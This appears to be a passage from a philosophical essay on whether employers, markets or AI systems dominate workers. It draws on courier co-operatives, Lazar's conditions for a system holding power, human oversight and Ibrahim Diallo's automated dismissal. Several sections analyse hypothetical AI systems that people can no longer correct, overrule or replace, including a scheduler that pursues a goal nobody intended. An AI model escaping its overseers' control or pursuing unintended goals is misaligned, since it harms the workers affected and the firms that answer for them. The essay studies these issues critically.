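| Investors own the platform | The multinational in Schreyer's study | A commercial firm using CoopCycle's software would belong here |
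| Couriers own the platform | A co-operative that voted for scores and automatic dismissals would belong here | The German collective |

CoopCycle's licence keeps one of these cells empty, at least for its own software, because it allows only co-operatives and non-profit or limited-profit organisations to use the program. An example in the other empty cell would be more revealing. If couriers voted to let a program dismiss anyone who scored below 0.75, we could ask a courier who scored 0.726 whether she felt she had a boss.

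*Beyond the algorithm* (Soto Aliaga, Milano and Jubany, 2026) compares two delivery co-operatives in Barcelona, Mensakas and Les Mercedes, which have the same form of ownership but use different software. The study draws on fieldwork between 2016 and 2024, 15 interviews and five focus groups. One co-operative relied on open-source co-operative software and the other on private tools from outside, but both put human coordination and democratic decisions at the centre of their work. This suggests that a co-operative can organise itself democratically without owning its software, although neither had adopted the full management system of a commercial platform.

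Human dispatchers may not be essential either. *Development of a Bio-Inspired Routing Algorithm According to Values of Solidarity* (2026) describes Señoritas Courier, a São Paulo co-operative of cis women and trans people. The co-operative began developing its own platform in 2023 with university researchers and the technology centre of a homeless workers' movement. The algorithm is meant to plan couriers' daily routes around where they start, the weight and volume they can carry, and how far they can ride. It takes over part of a dispatcher's job but treats those limits as fixed, whereas a commercial app might count a refusal to ride further as poor performance.

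Even if co-operatives do remove domination, ownership may not be the reason. Only three of the German collective's 15 members were shareholders in the legal partnership, but everyone could vote at the fortnightly meeting. The collective couldn't open up CoopCycle's code, but it could ask the developers for changes and sometimes got them within minutes. The members therefore had much more control over the rules than their legal ownership gave them. LogisticsCorp's works councils had no ownership, but they still secured workers' right to refuse the sensors. The comparison seems to be better evidence that control over the rules matters than that ownership does, although ownership is one of the more secure ways to get control.

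The comparison also doesn't tell us much about large organisations. Among 15 people, a member can raise a complaint at the next meeting and expect to be heard. Even there, newer members felt less able to give their opinions, according to one messenger who spoke to Schreyer. In a co-operative with 10,000 couriers, one vote would give a courier very little control over the program. Muldoon and Raekstad acknowledge that a class of managers could emerge within a co-operative and dominate members who don't use their democratic rights. They add that a strong ideology of harmony could make it harder to complain than in an ordinary firm.

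The collective paid its members the minimum wage, and they supplied their own equipment and had no formal employment contracts, though no boss had imposed these conditions on them. One messenger explained that a company without outside investors can take only "little baby steps".

### The market above the firm

Suppose a co-operative pays its couriers €15 an hour and each makes two deliveries an hour, so every delivery costs €7.50 in pay. An investor-funded rival then starts charging restaurants €5 per delivery. To match that price, the couriers would have to make three deliveries an hour or accept €10 an hour, and even then nothing would be left for other costs. If they refuse, restaurants may go elsewhere. Even without a boss, the members could vote unanimously to ride faster than any of them wants to.

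Rosa Luxemburg made this objection to co-operatives over a century ago. In a passage that Muldoon and Raekstad quote, she argued that workers in a co-operative have to treat themselves as a capitalist employer would, so co-operatives either become ordinary capitalist firms or dissolve. Muldoon and Raekstad answer that this has not held for every large co-operative, but they accept it as a reason for caution. The Barcelona co-operatives were still operating in 2024, and Soto Aliaga and colleagues report that these co-operatives too struggled with market pressure and competition from investor-funded platforms.

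Competition can make couriers drive themselves harder, and perhaps it also explains why bosses drive them. The classic version of this view is Karl Marx's, in *Capital* (1867). A shoemaker who sells shoes to buy bread has finished once he has the bread. A capitalist starts with money, buys materials and labour, and sells the product for more money. If he turns €100 into €110, he ends up with the same kind of thing he started with, so the process has no built-in end, and he puts the €110 back in. Marx described capital as a process that moves itself, with the capitalist carrying out its requirements. Competition forces individual capitalists to meet these requirements, whatever they prefer.

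Marx's view of machinery is harder to classify. He wrote that a worker uses a tool, but that in the factory the machine uses the worker. He also quoted two descriptions of the factory by Andrew Ure, an admirer of the system. The first describes many workers skilfully tending a set of machines, and the second describes a vast automaton with the workers as its organs. Marx thought the first could apply to any large-scale use of machinery, while the second was typical of its use by capital. He therefore blamed capital's use of machines rather than the machines themselves. This is close to Muldoon and Raekstad's position, except that Marx thought the factory owner was subject to capital too.

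The Danish philosopher Søren Mau, who defends the idea of impersonal domination today, borrows Marx's phrase "mute compulsion" for power that works through people's material circumstances rather than through violence or persuasion. Workers without land, tools or savings have to sell their labour to somebody, and capitalists have to compete with one another to remain capitalists. Mau thinks both relations matter, so his account doesn't treat the boss as just another victim of the market. In *Freedom in the Digital Age*, a dissertation on AI and republican freedom, Maas (2025) uses Mau's term when discussing workers who lack the freedom to change or leave their jobs.

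Impersonal domination can also explain the position of a woman looking for work, which the by-proxy view has trouble with. She can't pay her rent unless she accepts an employer, but no employer has any power over her yet, so we can't explain her lack of freedom by pointing to a boss. The historian of ideas Alex Gourevitch calls her position "structural domination", following nineteenth-century labour reformers who complained that the worker could not produce "without giving himself a boss".

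Critics answer that only agents can dominate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination, Pettit and Frank Lovett hold that to be dominated is to have a master. Laws, markets and customs can put masters in a position to dominate, but they aren't masters. Lovett imagines an island whose slaveholders all repent and sail away. The people they enslaved may still be poor and hungry, but nobody is left who can interfere with them at will, so Lovett thinks the domination has ended. He could similarly say that the jobseeker is in a bad position because any employer she finds will dominate her, and that the people who could change this are legislators, who are agents.

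Lovett's answer seems right about who gives the orders, but it can make the employer look freer than he is. His freedom depends on the firm. A platform with thin margins and three close rivals may have to penalise refusals or lose its customers. A dominant platform has more choice and may also be able to change the conditions under which it competes. Maas quotes Muldoon's observation that once-disruptive start-ups have become monopolies with the resources to lobby regulators. Even firms under pressure make different choices. LogisticsCorp, for example, agreed to use its sensor data only in anonymous form and carried on with the project.

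Owners and workers are not equally subject to the market. An owner who loses to a competitor may lose her business and have to look for a job, which is the position the worker started in. But if competition limits what one platform can concede, couriers have good reason to seek a rule that covers every platform.

### Can an AI system be the dominator?

In *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, Maas (2024) appears to disagree with Muldoon and Raekstad as well as with the Marxists. Maas examines AI systems in healthcare, finance, the courts and public administration. People depend on these systems for what neorepublicans call basic liberties, the freedoms they need to function as equals in society. Maas argues that if people can't hold a system to account, it has arbitrary power over those liberties. The published abstract describes this as domination "between the AI and the person subjected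 to the AI".

It wouldn't be enough for such a system to explain its decisions. Maas compares it to a dictator who tells his subjects exactly when and why he will interfere with them. They still can't make him act in their interests. Inviting people to help design the system isn't enough either if the developers can ignore them. Maas therefore wants regulation to give the public "participation teeth", a legal way to force developers to take account of their views. Similarly, showing a warehouse worker how the program calculated his rate doesn't give him any say over the target.

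The system itself matters less in Maas's argument than the abstract suggests. In the longer dissertation version, Maas calls it "short-hand" to speak of technology as an agent that dominates, because we can't separate what a system does from the people who build, use and interpret it. Maas argues that innovators, particularly AI labs, are the ones who dominate, and attributes this domination to an economic order that lets them release new technology before society has rules for it. This puts Maas closer to the by-proxy view than to the machine-authority view. But while Muldoon and Raekstad blame the company that manages the workers, Maas also blames the developers. If a supermarket buys a scheduling program, Maas's account gives us reason to ask what power its supplier has over the staff.

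Maas says in the dissertation that "potential successful innovators" dominate everyone in modern, digital societies, including people whom no AI system has yet affected. But by List and Pettit's standard, potential innovators are no more a group agent than a driver's passengers are. It would be easier to defend the claim that particular developers dominate the people who already depend on their systems.

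Maas suggests in a footnote that an algorithmic system can count as an agent, unlike a tree or a mountain, because it changes state depending on whom it interacts with. Neorepublicans usually apply a much stricter test, which requires an agent to act on beliefs and desires. A vending machine changes state when someone inserts a coin, but nobody thinks it dominates its customers.

A defender of the by-proxy view can also argue that the unaccountable party is the institution that uses the algorithm. Maas discusses a Dutch childcare benefits system that was more likely to flag people with a non-Dutch nationality as fraud risks. The system only assisted officials, so people in government could have reviewed its results or stopped using it. The parents' complaint was against a public authority that used a biased system and failed to correct it. Saying that the system dominated them could even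 understate the authority's responsibility, much as a manager might blame "the algorithm" for a dismissal he could have stopped.

But anyone who treats a firm as an agent because of how its votes and procedures fit together can't exclude software merely for lacking a brain, since a firm doesn't have one of its own either. And the answer about the Dutch authority works only because officials could have intervened. If an employer could no longer tell what its system was doing, or couldn't overrule it without closing down, the fact that the employer chose the system would make it blameworthy, like the farmer with the bull. Whether the system itself would then have power over the workers depends on what a system needs to hold power of its own, which Seth Lazar's conditions address.

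## When would a system hold power of its own?

An employer can lose control of its software without the software gaining any power. Suppose a corrupted file makes a supermarket's rota program assign shifts at random. The manager can't stop it until an engineer arrives, but it would be odd to say that the program rules the staff, since it isn't aiming at anything. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that AI can disrupt people's control over what they care about without gaining control itself.

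Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, proposes three conditions for a system to have power. Roughly, a system very likely has power over a person if:

- it can substantially affect her,
- it has the ability to do otherwise, and
- no other agent effectively controls it.

According to Lazar, a program that applies rules written in advance might be only a tool, in which case the people who put it in place have the power. A system might exercise power itself if its behaviour comes from its own learning and it works at a speed and scale that its designers and deployers can't effectively control.

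Learning, speed and scale don't always occur together. A system following a fixed rule might send 5,000 dismissal notices before anyone in the office had read one, but whoever wrote the rule had already determined which workers would get them. A trained model might produce a café's rota, but if the rota covers six people and the owner reads it every Sunday, she can correct it.

Learning can make a system hard to predict, but that alone doesn't remove human control. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) quotes Andreas Matthias's argument that the makers of a learning machine can't be responsible for behaviour they couldn't have predicted. List doubts that unpredictability alone excuses them. The café owner could still change a human deputy's rota even though she couldn't predict it.

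### How large an effect?

If a program cuts a shop assistant from 30 hours a week to 12, at €13 an hour, her weekly pay falls from €390 to €156, which anyone would count as a substantial effect. Moving her shift from Tuesday to Wednesday usually has no such effect, unless she has to collect a child on Wednesdays.

Lazar measures power by its degree, scope and concentration. Degree is how large and robust the effects on a person are, scope is how much of her life they cover, and concentration is how many people are subject to the same power. A program that took five minutes of paid time a day from each of 20,000 workers would have little power over any one of them, but together they would lose almost 1,700 paid hours a day.

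Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, adds that power is one-way, meaning that the powerful party can shape the other's prospects but not vice versa. Power in workplaces is rarely entirely one-way. The Amazon workers who scanned ten books in a row to look fast had some influence over the system that timed them, though much less than it had over them.

### What kind of agent?

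Lazar treats power as a relation between agents, so a system that isn't an agent can't hold power. List defines an intentional agent much as neorepublicans do, as something that acts on its beliefs and goals. A trained scheduling system could meet this definition. For example, it might have a record that Saturday evening is two people short, have a full rota as its goal, and keep sending offers until two people accept.

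List accepts that some weaker systems are better described as advanced tools. To tell the difference, we can borrow a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and ask whether treating a system as an agent helps us to explain and predict what it does. It doesn't help with a spreadsheet that gives each Sunday shift to whoever has gone longest without one. The spreadsheet might seem to qualify, because it has a record of past Sundays and we could say that it "wants" to share them out, but anyone with a calendar can work out who is next. Treating the trained scheduler as an agent might help. If the model uses hundreds of inputs, the easiest way to predict it could be to suppose that it expects students to cancel before their exams and is trying to avoid gaps.

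It is less obvious how a program could ever do otherwise. Many programs are deterministic, so the same inputs and internal state always produce the same output. List (2024) argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system. The scheduler has only one possible next step if we describe it by every bit in its memory, but many memory states fit a description of its goal and its information about the staff, so at that level it could offer the shift to Ana, Ben or Chloe. List thinks the second level is the relevant one for choice. We treat people the same way, since we don't inspect a voter's neurons before saying that she could have voted for another party.

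This makes the condition fairly easy to meet. In an abstract reprinted by Neuroscience News, Frank Martela applies List's account to language models combined with memory and planning, and concludes that they have "functional free will". *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* objects that List's account conflates functional autonomy with responsibility. The objection matters if we want to blame the scheduler, but a system can hold power without being responsible for what it does. Subjects have reason to fear the orders of a king who has lost his mind, even though he may not be responsible for them.

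Power doesn't require consciousness either. List argues that we have very good reasons to think firms have no experiences of their own, yet they qualify as agents and can have considerable power. A responsible agent must also be able to judge what is right and wrong and respond to that judgement, but List argues that this too depends on what the agent can do, not on what it feels. So a worker who wants to know whether a program has power over her doesn't first need to find out whether the program is conscious.

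The bull loose on the footpath doesn't seem to have power over walkers in the way that an employer has power over staff, yet it meets Lazar's conditions if they are taken literally. It can badly hurt a walker, it could charge or not charge, and the farmer can't call it off. Lazar can exclude the bull because he describes power as a social relation within society. Unlike the bull, the scheduler has a place in an institution. Payroll staff pay people for the hours it assigns, and an assistant can get more of those hours by behaving in ways it rewards.

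### Four parts of effective control

In practice, the third condition will often decide whether a system holds power of its own. Knowing what a system is doing, correcting it, overruling it and replacing it at a bearable cost are separate abilities, and a firm can have some without the others.

Lazar gives three reasons why it can be hard to know what a system does: its owner may keep it secret, it may have too many parts for anyone to follow, or it may have learned patterns that even experts can't interpret. Secrecy differs from the other two because somebody still knows what the system does. Lazar's example is COMPAS, a secret program made by Northpointe that informs decisions about pre-trial detention in the United States. Northpointe's chief executive can influence decisions across many jurisdictions by choosing one definition of fairness over another. If a supermarket rents a secret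 program to score its staff, it may lose control to the supplier, but not to the program. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation (2025)* similarly warns that AI systems can mask where control lies, because providers may keep more influence than they publicly acknowledge.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) requires only that the person overseeing a system knows enough to recognise a risk and do something about it, so the firm needn't understand everything. A store manager who can see that three students lost all their Saturday shifts in the same week knows enough to act, even if no one can tell her which of the model's inputs caused it.

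Correcting a system means changing how it will behave from now on, for example by giving it a different goal or training it on different data. If every change has effects the firm can't foresee, the firm can alter the system but lacks the control needed to correct it. For example, engineers might retrain the scheduler to be fairer to students and find that it starts cutting parents' hours.

Overruling means reversing a particular decision, and here speed and scale matter most. Suppose the scheduler makes 900 shift changes a week in one large store, and the manager needs two minutes to check each. Checking them all would take 30 hours, so if she has three hours, she can check only 90. If 45 of the 900 changes are unreasonable and she picks 90 at random to check, she will find four or five unreasonable ones on average. But if the 45 people affected can complain to her directly, she can check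 all their cases in an hour and a half. The manager therefore has much more control over the system when staff can reach her, even though the system is just as fast.

She also needs her decisions to remain in effect. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for interventions that only seem to make a difference, such as pressing a stop button that doesn't work. If the scheduler recalculates the rota every night and undoes the manager's changes, her edit button is a pseudo-option. People may notice when they lack a real choice. In *Don't blame me (2026)*, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw themselves as less causally connected to a drone crash.

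Replacing the system is a firm's last resort, and the firm has to be able to afford it. But a firm can control a system that it can't do without. A supermarket would lose its frozen stock if it turned off its freezers, but it still controls them because the staff can set the temperature. An irreplaceable system threatens the firm's control mainly when the firm also can't correct or overrule it.

A firm can also have all four abilities and still lack control if the people who hold them don't talk to one another. Suppose the personnel office hears the complaints, the engineers can retrain the model, and only the finance director can cancel the contract. Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. In this firm, the personnel office senses problems but others have the power to intervene, so the loop is incomplete unless someone passes the complaints on.

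### Does unused control count?

An operations manager might have the power to change the scheduler and never use it. In a 1978 passage quoted in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (Di Nucci, 2013), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt discussed a similar case, in which a driver coasts downhill, satisfied with the car's speed and direction, and never touches the controls. Frankfurt thought that the car still moved under the driver's guidance, because he was "prepared to intervene if necessary" and in a position to do so more or less effectively.

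An operations manager who reads the scheduler's report every morning is in control even if she never finds anything to change. If her edit button doesn't work, she isn't in control, because she can't intervene. If she muted the reports two years ago and has forgotten about them, she is like a driver who has fallen asleep, who could steer if he woke up but isn't guiding the car now.

Sterz and colleagues point out that supervising software can be so dull that an ordinary person's mind wanders. They also discuss automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output instead of looking for information oneself. A manager who has approved 2,000 sensible rotas may not read the next one carefully.

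Neorepublicans would say that the firm still dominates the assistant whose hours the scheduler cut while the manager slept, but a firm can dominate her without deciding her hours. In practice, what matters to her is whether a person would respond to a complaint. If someone reads it within a few days and can restore her hours, the firm's control is real, though slow. If she gets only automatic replies, it makes little difference to her that the manager could in theory have intervened.

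### The manager nobody supervises

Human managers can meet Lazar's conditions too. The manager of a supermarket branch on a remote island might decide who works on Sundays. She could decide differently, and nobody from head office has visited in five years. We would still say that the chain employs the staff and rules them through her. If poor supervision doesn't give her power of her own, why would it give a program such power?

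One possible reply is that the island manager, like any unwatched delegate, has power of her own alongside the chain's. The conditions determine who has power but not whose authority the orders carry. A program that met them could also have power over staff who still worked for the firm. But having some discretion isn't enough to meet them, and "discretion" can refer to quite different situations.

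A manager may have some discretion in carrying out her instructions. Suppose the chain tells her to fill the Sunday shifts within a wage budget, and she picks Ana over Ben. The chain wanted someone to choose, either choice serves its purpose, and a regional director could reverse hers. The chain rules through her, as it would through scheduling software that filled the same shifts under the same limits. A referee whom List quotes makes this comparison about liability law, saying that an employer acts through its employees to advance its own purposes, and that the owner of an AI system may act through the system in the same way.

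The island manager begins to hold power of her own when nobody checks her decisions, even if her mandate stays the same. What happens to the staff then depends on her, even if she chooses exactly as the chain would wish. The chain keeps its power as long as it could send someone to the island next week and act on what he found.

A manager may also pursue goals that no principal chose, such as favouring staff who buy vegetables from her husband. Software can produce a similar result without having private interests. Suppose engineers want a full rota, so they reward a scheduler for the share of its offers that staff accept. The scheduler could raise that share by making offers only to people who never refuse. This could drive out everyone who sometimes says no, which nobody at the firm wanted.

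A scheduler can pursue the wrong goal and still have very little power, as when a manager notices the pattern on Monday and removes the scheduler on Tuesday. Even a scheduler with exactly the goal the firm intended could have a great deal of power if no one were able to correct it.

Finally, a manager may have authority, meaning a recognised right to command. On her first morning she has no unchecked discretion and no schemes of her own, but the staff follow her instructions because she holds the post. She would still have this authority if head office monitored everything she did.

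*The Authority Resolution Framework (2026)* gives a reason to think software is a better instrument than any human manager. Human managers have ambitions, so they don't always do what the organisation wants. An AI agent with no ambition is "a perfect instrument" for whoever sets its objective, the actions it may take, and the data it relies on. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction (2026)* also considers who can change a system, though it is about AI companions, not workplaces. Its argument applies to current and foreseeable systems, which can't resist their provider's interventions.

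This is a good argument about systems their owners understand. A firm can rewrite a program's objective overnight, but it can't rewrite the island manager's. However, the engineers who rewarded accepted offers also set the objective, and they got a result they didn't want. An instrument is perfect only for someone who can predict what it will do, or at least correct it afterwards. Owners lose control of a system, even one that doesn't resist them, if they can't follow what it does and can't manage without it.

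### Five arrangements

The table applies Lazar's conditions to five invented workplaces.

| Arrangement | Can it substantially affect staff? | Could it do otherwise? | Does anyone else effectively control it? | Who has the power? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A spreadsheet gives each Sunday shift to whoever has gone longest without one | Yes | No, it applies one rule | Yes, the manager can change the rule in a minute | The firm |
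| A trained model proposes a rota for 12 people, and the manager rewrites whatever she dislikes | Only through the manager | Yes | Yes, the manager | The firm and its manager |
| A trained scheduler makes 900 changes a week, and a manager can reverse any that staff complain about | Yes | Yes | Largely, though many decisions pass unseen | Mainly the firm, and to a small extent the system |
| A supplier's secret trained model scores couriers and closes their accounts, and the employer can't see or change the scores | Yes | Probably | Yes, the supplier | The supplier, and the employer if it can cancel the contract |
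| A trained system hires, schedules, pays and dismisses staff at 300 warehouses, and nobody can reliably correct, overrule or replace it | Yes | Yes | No | Very likely the system |

If the manager in the second arrangement began approving every proposal without reading it, the model would affect the staff almost as directly as the scheduler in the third arrangement does, with no change to the software. She could still start reading the proposals again, so the firm would keep most of its power.

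In the fifth arrangement, suppose the company would lose €6 million a month without the system and has €20 million in cash. Building a replacement would take nine months, but the money would run out in the fourth. The directors can still shut the system down, and a defender of the by-proxy view could rightly say that they choose every month not to. They therefore keep one crude power over the staff, which is to end everyone's job at once. But they can't give a particular packer her hours back, so to get them she has to do whatever the system rewards.

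The directors would still be responsible for a good deal. List holds that people may share responsibility for what an AI system does if they knowingly operated, authorised or designed it. The directors authorised this one, so, like the farmer with the bull, they could be to blame for harm they can no longer stop.

*The Digital Gorilla (2026)* already counts AI as a centre of power alongside the state, enterprises and people. This general description hides the differences between the five workplaces in the table. Four of them use trained models, but the system has most of the power in only one of those four.

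### How power shifts by degrees

"Bearable cost" has no natural cut-off, so power can move from a firm to its system gradually. Suppose the scheduler takes an eight-hour Saturday shift away from an assistant for no good reason. She loses €104. The store also loses, say, €20, because unhappy staff are more likely to leave. If a manager can review and reverse the decision for €5 worth of time, the store gains by reversing it. If the review costs €40, because the manager has to ask an engineer what happened, the store will let the decision stand.

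The more it costs to intervene, the more the system can do to staff before anyone at the firm finds it worth stopping. Managers weigh that cost against the firm's loss, so the assistant's €104 loss doesn't count unless they care about her for her own sake.

It can be hard to tell a firm that can't intervene from one that won't. A store that could restore a worker's shift for €40 and declines to is using its own power badly, and the worker can fairly blame its managers. A warehouse company that would go bankrupt if it intervened can't realistically do so. Reasonable people could disagree about where, between these two cases, a firm becomes unable to intervene rather than unwilling.

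Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control of lower-level goals without losing control of higher-level ones. The store's managers may not know who will work next Tuesday but still decide how many Sundays anyone can be asked to work.

This may help with an apparent tension in Lazar's work. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar says that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude seem "pretty clear cases" of systems that exercise power over their users. But in a footnote to *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) says that our relations with bots are, so far, reducible to relations with the people who design or deploy them. Perhaps both claims are partly right. The chatbot has some power in a conversation, because no employee of the company decides what it tells a particular user. But the company still has power over what such conversations are like, because it can retrain the chatbot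 or withdraw it.

Delegating more decisions to a system doesn't by itself give it power. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people who delegate may keep decision rights, alternatives to the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They are writing about humanity as a whole, but the same safeguards are useful to a supermarket. If its managers stop making rotas by hand, it should worry more about losing the last person who knows how to make one than about how many decisions the scheduler makes.

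### Power without authority

Even the warehouse system in the last row of the table might have no authority. *The Authority Resolution Framework* draws on the sociologist Max Weber, who distinguished between the ability to get one's way despite resistance, the likelihood that people will obey a command, and the formal right to give one. The packers may do what the system rewards only because they need the hours. If so, the system has power over them but no authority, like a protection racket that extorts shopkeepers.

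People might also treat a system's instructions as binding. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* gives the example of an AI teacher that tells pupils to hand in their homework. The pupils may come to feel that they ought to obey the AI teacher itself, not just the head teacher who put it there. The AI teacher would then have de facto authority, whatever the school's rules were.

Whether anyone ought to accept such authority is a separate question. Lazar argues that good results aren't enough to justify power, and that the powerful must also follow proper procedures and be the right people to hold that power in that institution. The warehouse system might share out hours more fairly than any manager did and still not meet the last requirement, because neither the packers nor the directors agreed that it should have the final say.

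A person can also keep authority after losing power. The packers' contracts still place them under the company's direction, so a warehouse manager still has the right to put someone on the early shift. She enters the change, the packer agrees to come in, and overnight the system gives the shift to somebody else.

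## What if the orders continue and nobody is deciding?

In March 2017, the computers at a company in Los Angeles began to treat Ibrahim Diallo, a software developer there, as a former employee, although nobody at the company had decided to dismiss him. His managers could not say what had overruled them, unlike a warehouse manager who finds that a program has undone her rota overnight.

### Diallo's three weeks

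Diallo told the story in a blog post that the BBC's *The man who was fired by a machine* (2018) quotes at length. He was eight months into a three-year contract. According to iTWire's *Sacked by AI, tech worker found humans could do nothing* (2018), the first sign of trouble was a worried call from his recruiter, who had received an email about him. The next day his key card stopped working, and a colleague noticed the word "Inactive" beside his name in the team's task-tracking program. On 10 March the director asked the support staff what was going on, and they replied that the company had terminated Diallo as of 1 March. By the company's records, he had been an ex-employee for about a week before anybody noticed.

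According to an account in the AI Incident Database, the director laughed, told support to restore everything and told Diallo to come in the next day. When Diallo did, he could use only one of his computers, and two security guards arrived with an emailed instruction to escort him out. In *The Machine Fired Me*, Tesio quotes Diallo's post, in which someone asks, "Who the hell is sending those emails!?" For three weeks Diallo received copies of the correspondence about his case as it went to more and more senior people, none of whom could do anything.

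It eventually emerged that a larger company had recently bought Diallo's employer and was moving staff records to a new system. His previous manager, who had been laid off but kept on to work from home during the transition, never renewed Diallo's contract in that system. When the contract's end date came, the system "didn't ask for anybody's opinion or confirmation", Diallo says in the ABC's *A robot didn't take Ibrahim's job, but it did fire him* (2018).

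After that, each completed order triggered another. Disabling the key card sent security an email about dismissed employees, and any later attempt to use the card raised an alert. Further orders closed his accounts one by one. The blog post *HAL has entered the building* quotes Diallo as saying that there was no way to stop the process, which took several days. The company let it finish, then rehired him as a new employee, with new paperwork and a new card. It didn't pay him for the three weeks. His co-workers had become distant, and he took the next job that came up.

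This is Diallo's account, and he offers parts of the explanation as guesses. He describes his managers as powerless, but he also told the ABC that "they agreed" he had to go when they apparently saw the guards' emails. A program can disable a key card, but guards had to walk him out. They did so because they accepted the email as binding, which gave the email de facto authority in that building.

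One reader of *HAL has entered the building* asked what kind of workplace obeys an email regardless of who sent it. It is probably quite an ordinary one. A guard who admitted anyone a manager vouched for would be easy to get past, so it makes sense to have him follow the records. This becomes a problem when the records are wrong and the guard doesn't know who can correct them.

### Who chose the default?

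An article in The Conversation pointed out that the company's systems used no artificial intelligence, although some reports had blamed it. The systems contained no model of what a personnel expert knows, and they didn't learn from data. The article concluded that the problem was the absence of AI, and that a smarter system would make fewer such mistakes. Such a system might have detected that the dismissal was probably an error, since the man's managers were still giving him work. But without a way for people to intervene, any mistake it did make would have been just as hard to stop.

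The program was only a tool by Lazar's conditions, because it applied a fixed rule. But it was an odd tool, since none of the managers Diallo dealt with wanted what it was doing.

People had still decided what would happen if a manager did nothing. Suppose 1,000 contracts come up for renewal in a year. The firm wants to keep 900 of the workers and let 100 go, and managers forget to enter their decision in 2 per cent of cases. If contracts end by default, 18 people lose jobs that the firm wanted them to keep, whereas if contracts renew by default, two people stay whom the firm meant to let go. Whoever chooses to end contracts by default decides that workers will bear most of the harm from managers' forgetfulness.

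A company can have good reasons to end access automatically. A former employee with a working key card is a security risk. Another reader of the blog post, who seemed to know such systems, said that ending access by expiry date is sometimes necessary, but that you would hope a person could intervene at some points. Diallo's company could have kept its rule and asked a manager to confirm each dismissal.

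### The day after the legislator dies

Somebody at Diallo's company eventually found the cause. In *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination* (2015), the political theorist Gwilym David Blunt imagines a case in which that wouldn't help. A legislator gives a country a set of apartheid laws and dies soon afterward. Automata enforce the laws impartially, and nobody can reprogram them. The case raises the question of who rules the country after the legislator's death.

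The legislator is a poor candidate because he can no longer change the laws he wrote or enjoy the result. The philosopher Niko Kolodny even sees an advantage in laws inherited from the "dead hand of the past", because we have no continuing social relations with the dead and so they can't be our superiors.

The privileged group benefits from the laws, but Blunt argues that its members don't dominate the others, because they have no more influence over anyone's status than the others do. No person in the country of automata helps to enforce the laws either, whereas in an ordinary discriminatory state a university official might reject applicants of the wrong religion. Blunt calls such an official an "agent of domination" because she supports the system, but not a "dominating agent", because she can't choose whom to admit. Diallo's guards were perhaps in a similar position to the official.

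Blunt's stipulation that nobody can reprogram the machines matters a great deal here. If the privileged group could smash the machines or cut off their electricity, and chose not to, it would have power over everyone else after all. The school governors who could change a dead founder's statutes were in that position.

That leaves the automata and the system of laws they enforce. Blunt rules out the automata because they are "only machines with no will of their own". He tentatively concludes that this could be "pure" systemic domination, in which the system dominates people and no agent does. He calls the example fanciful and doesn't think it a pressing problem. His conclusion fits badly with the definition he reaches at the end of the paper, which requires an agent with the capacity to interfere in people's choices. The only agent who shaped this regime is dead, so Blunt would have to drop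 that requirement to count the regime as domination.

Dorothea Gädeke's work suggests how he might do so. *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) discusses an example in which a mugger in a park could overpower men and women alike but, because the society is sexist, can expect effective punishment only if he attacks a man. Gädeke places the domination in the women's lower standing, which exists whether or not a mugger comes along. The people under Blunt's automata also have a lower standing, and the legislator's death does not raise it.

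Sparks and Jayaram themselves favour a different conclusion, at least for government. If being dominated means being subject to somebody's will, replacing an official with a machine that has no will should make people freer, because nobody has to flatter a machine or worry about its mood. But their conditions include that the people's representatives put the system in place, that citizens can contest its decisions, and that it considers only factors everyone can accept. Blunt's regime fails these conditions, and so does their own example of a bank that automates loan decisions without giving customers any say. They think the bank's software merely transmits the bankers' will, and most employers' software is more like the bank's.

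A stricter neorepublican could say that the automata leave people badly off but not dominated, as Lovett says of the islanders whose slaveholders sail away. But on Lovett's island the interference stops when the masters leave, while under the automata it continues, and an applicant whom the laws exclude from a job is still refused. She has lost only the chance to plead with someone, and it would be strange if that loss made her free.

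Muldoon and Raekstad don't need to settle whether a system can dominate without an agent, because workplaces have identifiable owners. Diallo's company had owners throughout his three weeks, and they could presumably have switched off the whole system at some cost, even though it looked to him and his managers as if he were under something like Blunt's automata.

### Rule by nobody

The political theorist Hannah Arendt thought large organisations could put people in this position without machines. In an essay on violence for The New York Review of Books, she wrote that a fully developed bureaucracy leaves nobody to argue with or bring grievances to. She called this "a tyranny without a tyrant" and insisted that "the rule by Nobody is not no-rule". The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Bureaucratic Danger in Academia* (2022) explains her phrase to mean that thousands of people do their assigned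 duties and together organise a society, but no one is ultimately responsible for it.

Diallo's case closely resembles her description. The guards and support staff were doing their jobs, and the director's job didn't include stopping the process. "I could not identify who fired me," he told the ABC. Sparks and Jayaram observe that we can complain about a clerk who had no discretion, but we can't really blame him. We can blame whoever designed the rules, though designers can often say, sometimes truthfully, that they didn't foresee the result.

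John Dewey described something similar in the 1920s, in a passage that Lazar uses as the epigraph to *Automatic Authorities*. Dewey compares humanity to a child playing with immensely powerful tools. The tool becomes the master and seems to act on purpose, "not because it has a will but because man has not".

Diallo's manager and director both wanted him back, but for three weeks the firm had no procedure for turning their wishes into an order that the guards and support staff would follow. If Dewey is right, the program seemed to have a will because the firm as a whole had none on this matter.

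Negligence explains why nobody was deciding in Diallo's case. Somebody forgot a renewal, somebody laid off the man who was supposed to enter it, and somebody bought or built a process with no way to stop it. But knowing who was at fault doesn't tell us who could have helped Diallo on the day the guards came.

Even when nobody decided on a dismissal, someone may have been able to reverse it. Diallo's company took him back, so someone there had the power to rehire him even while the process was running. Whoever had that power was slow or didn't know it was up to them to act. "Nobody rules" is a distinct answer only when no one could change the outcome even if they understood it, and the system itself doesn't meet the conditions for having power. Blunt's country fits that description, but Diallo's workplace didn't, and I know of no other workplace that does.

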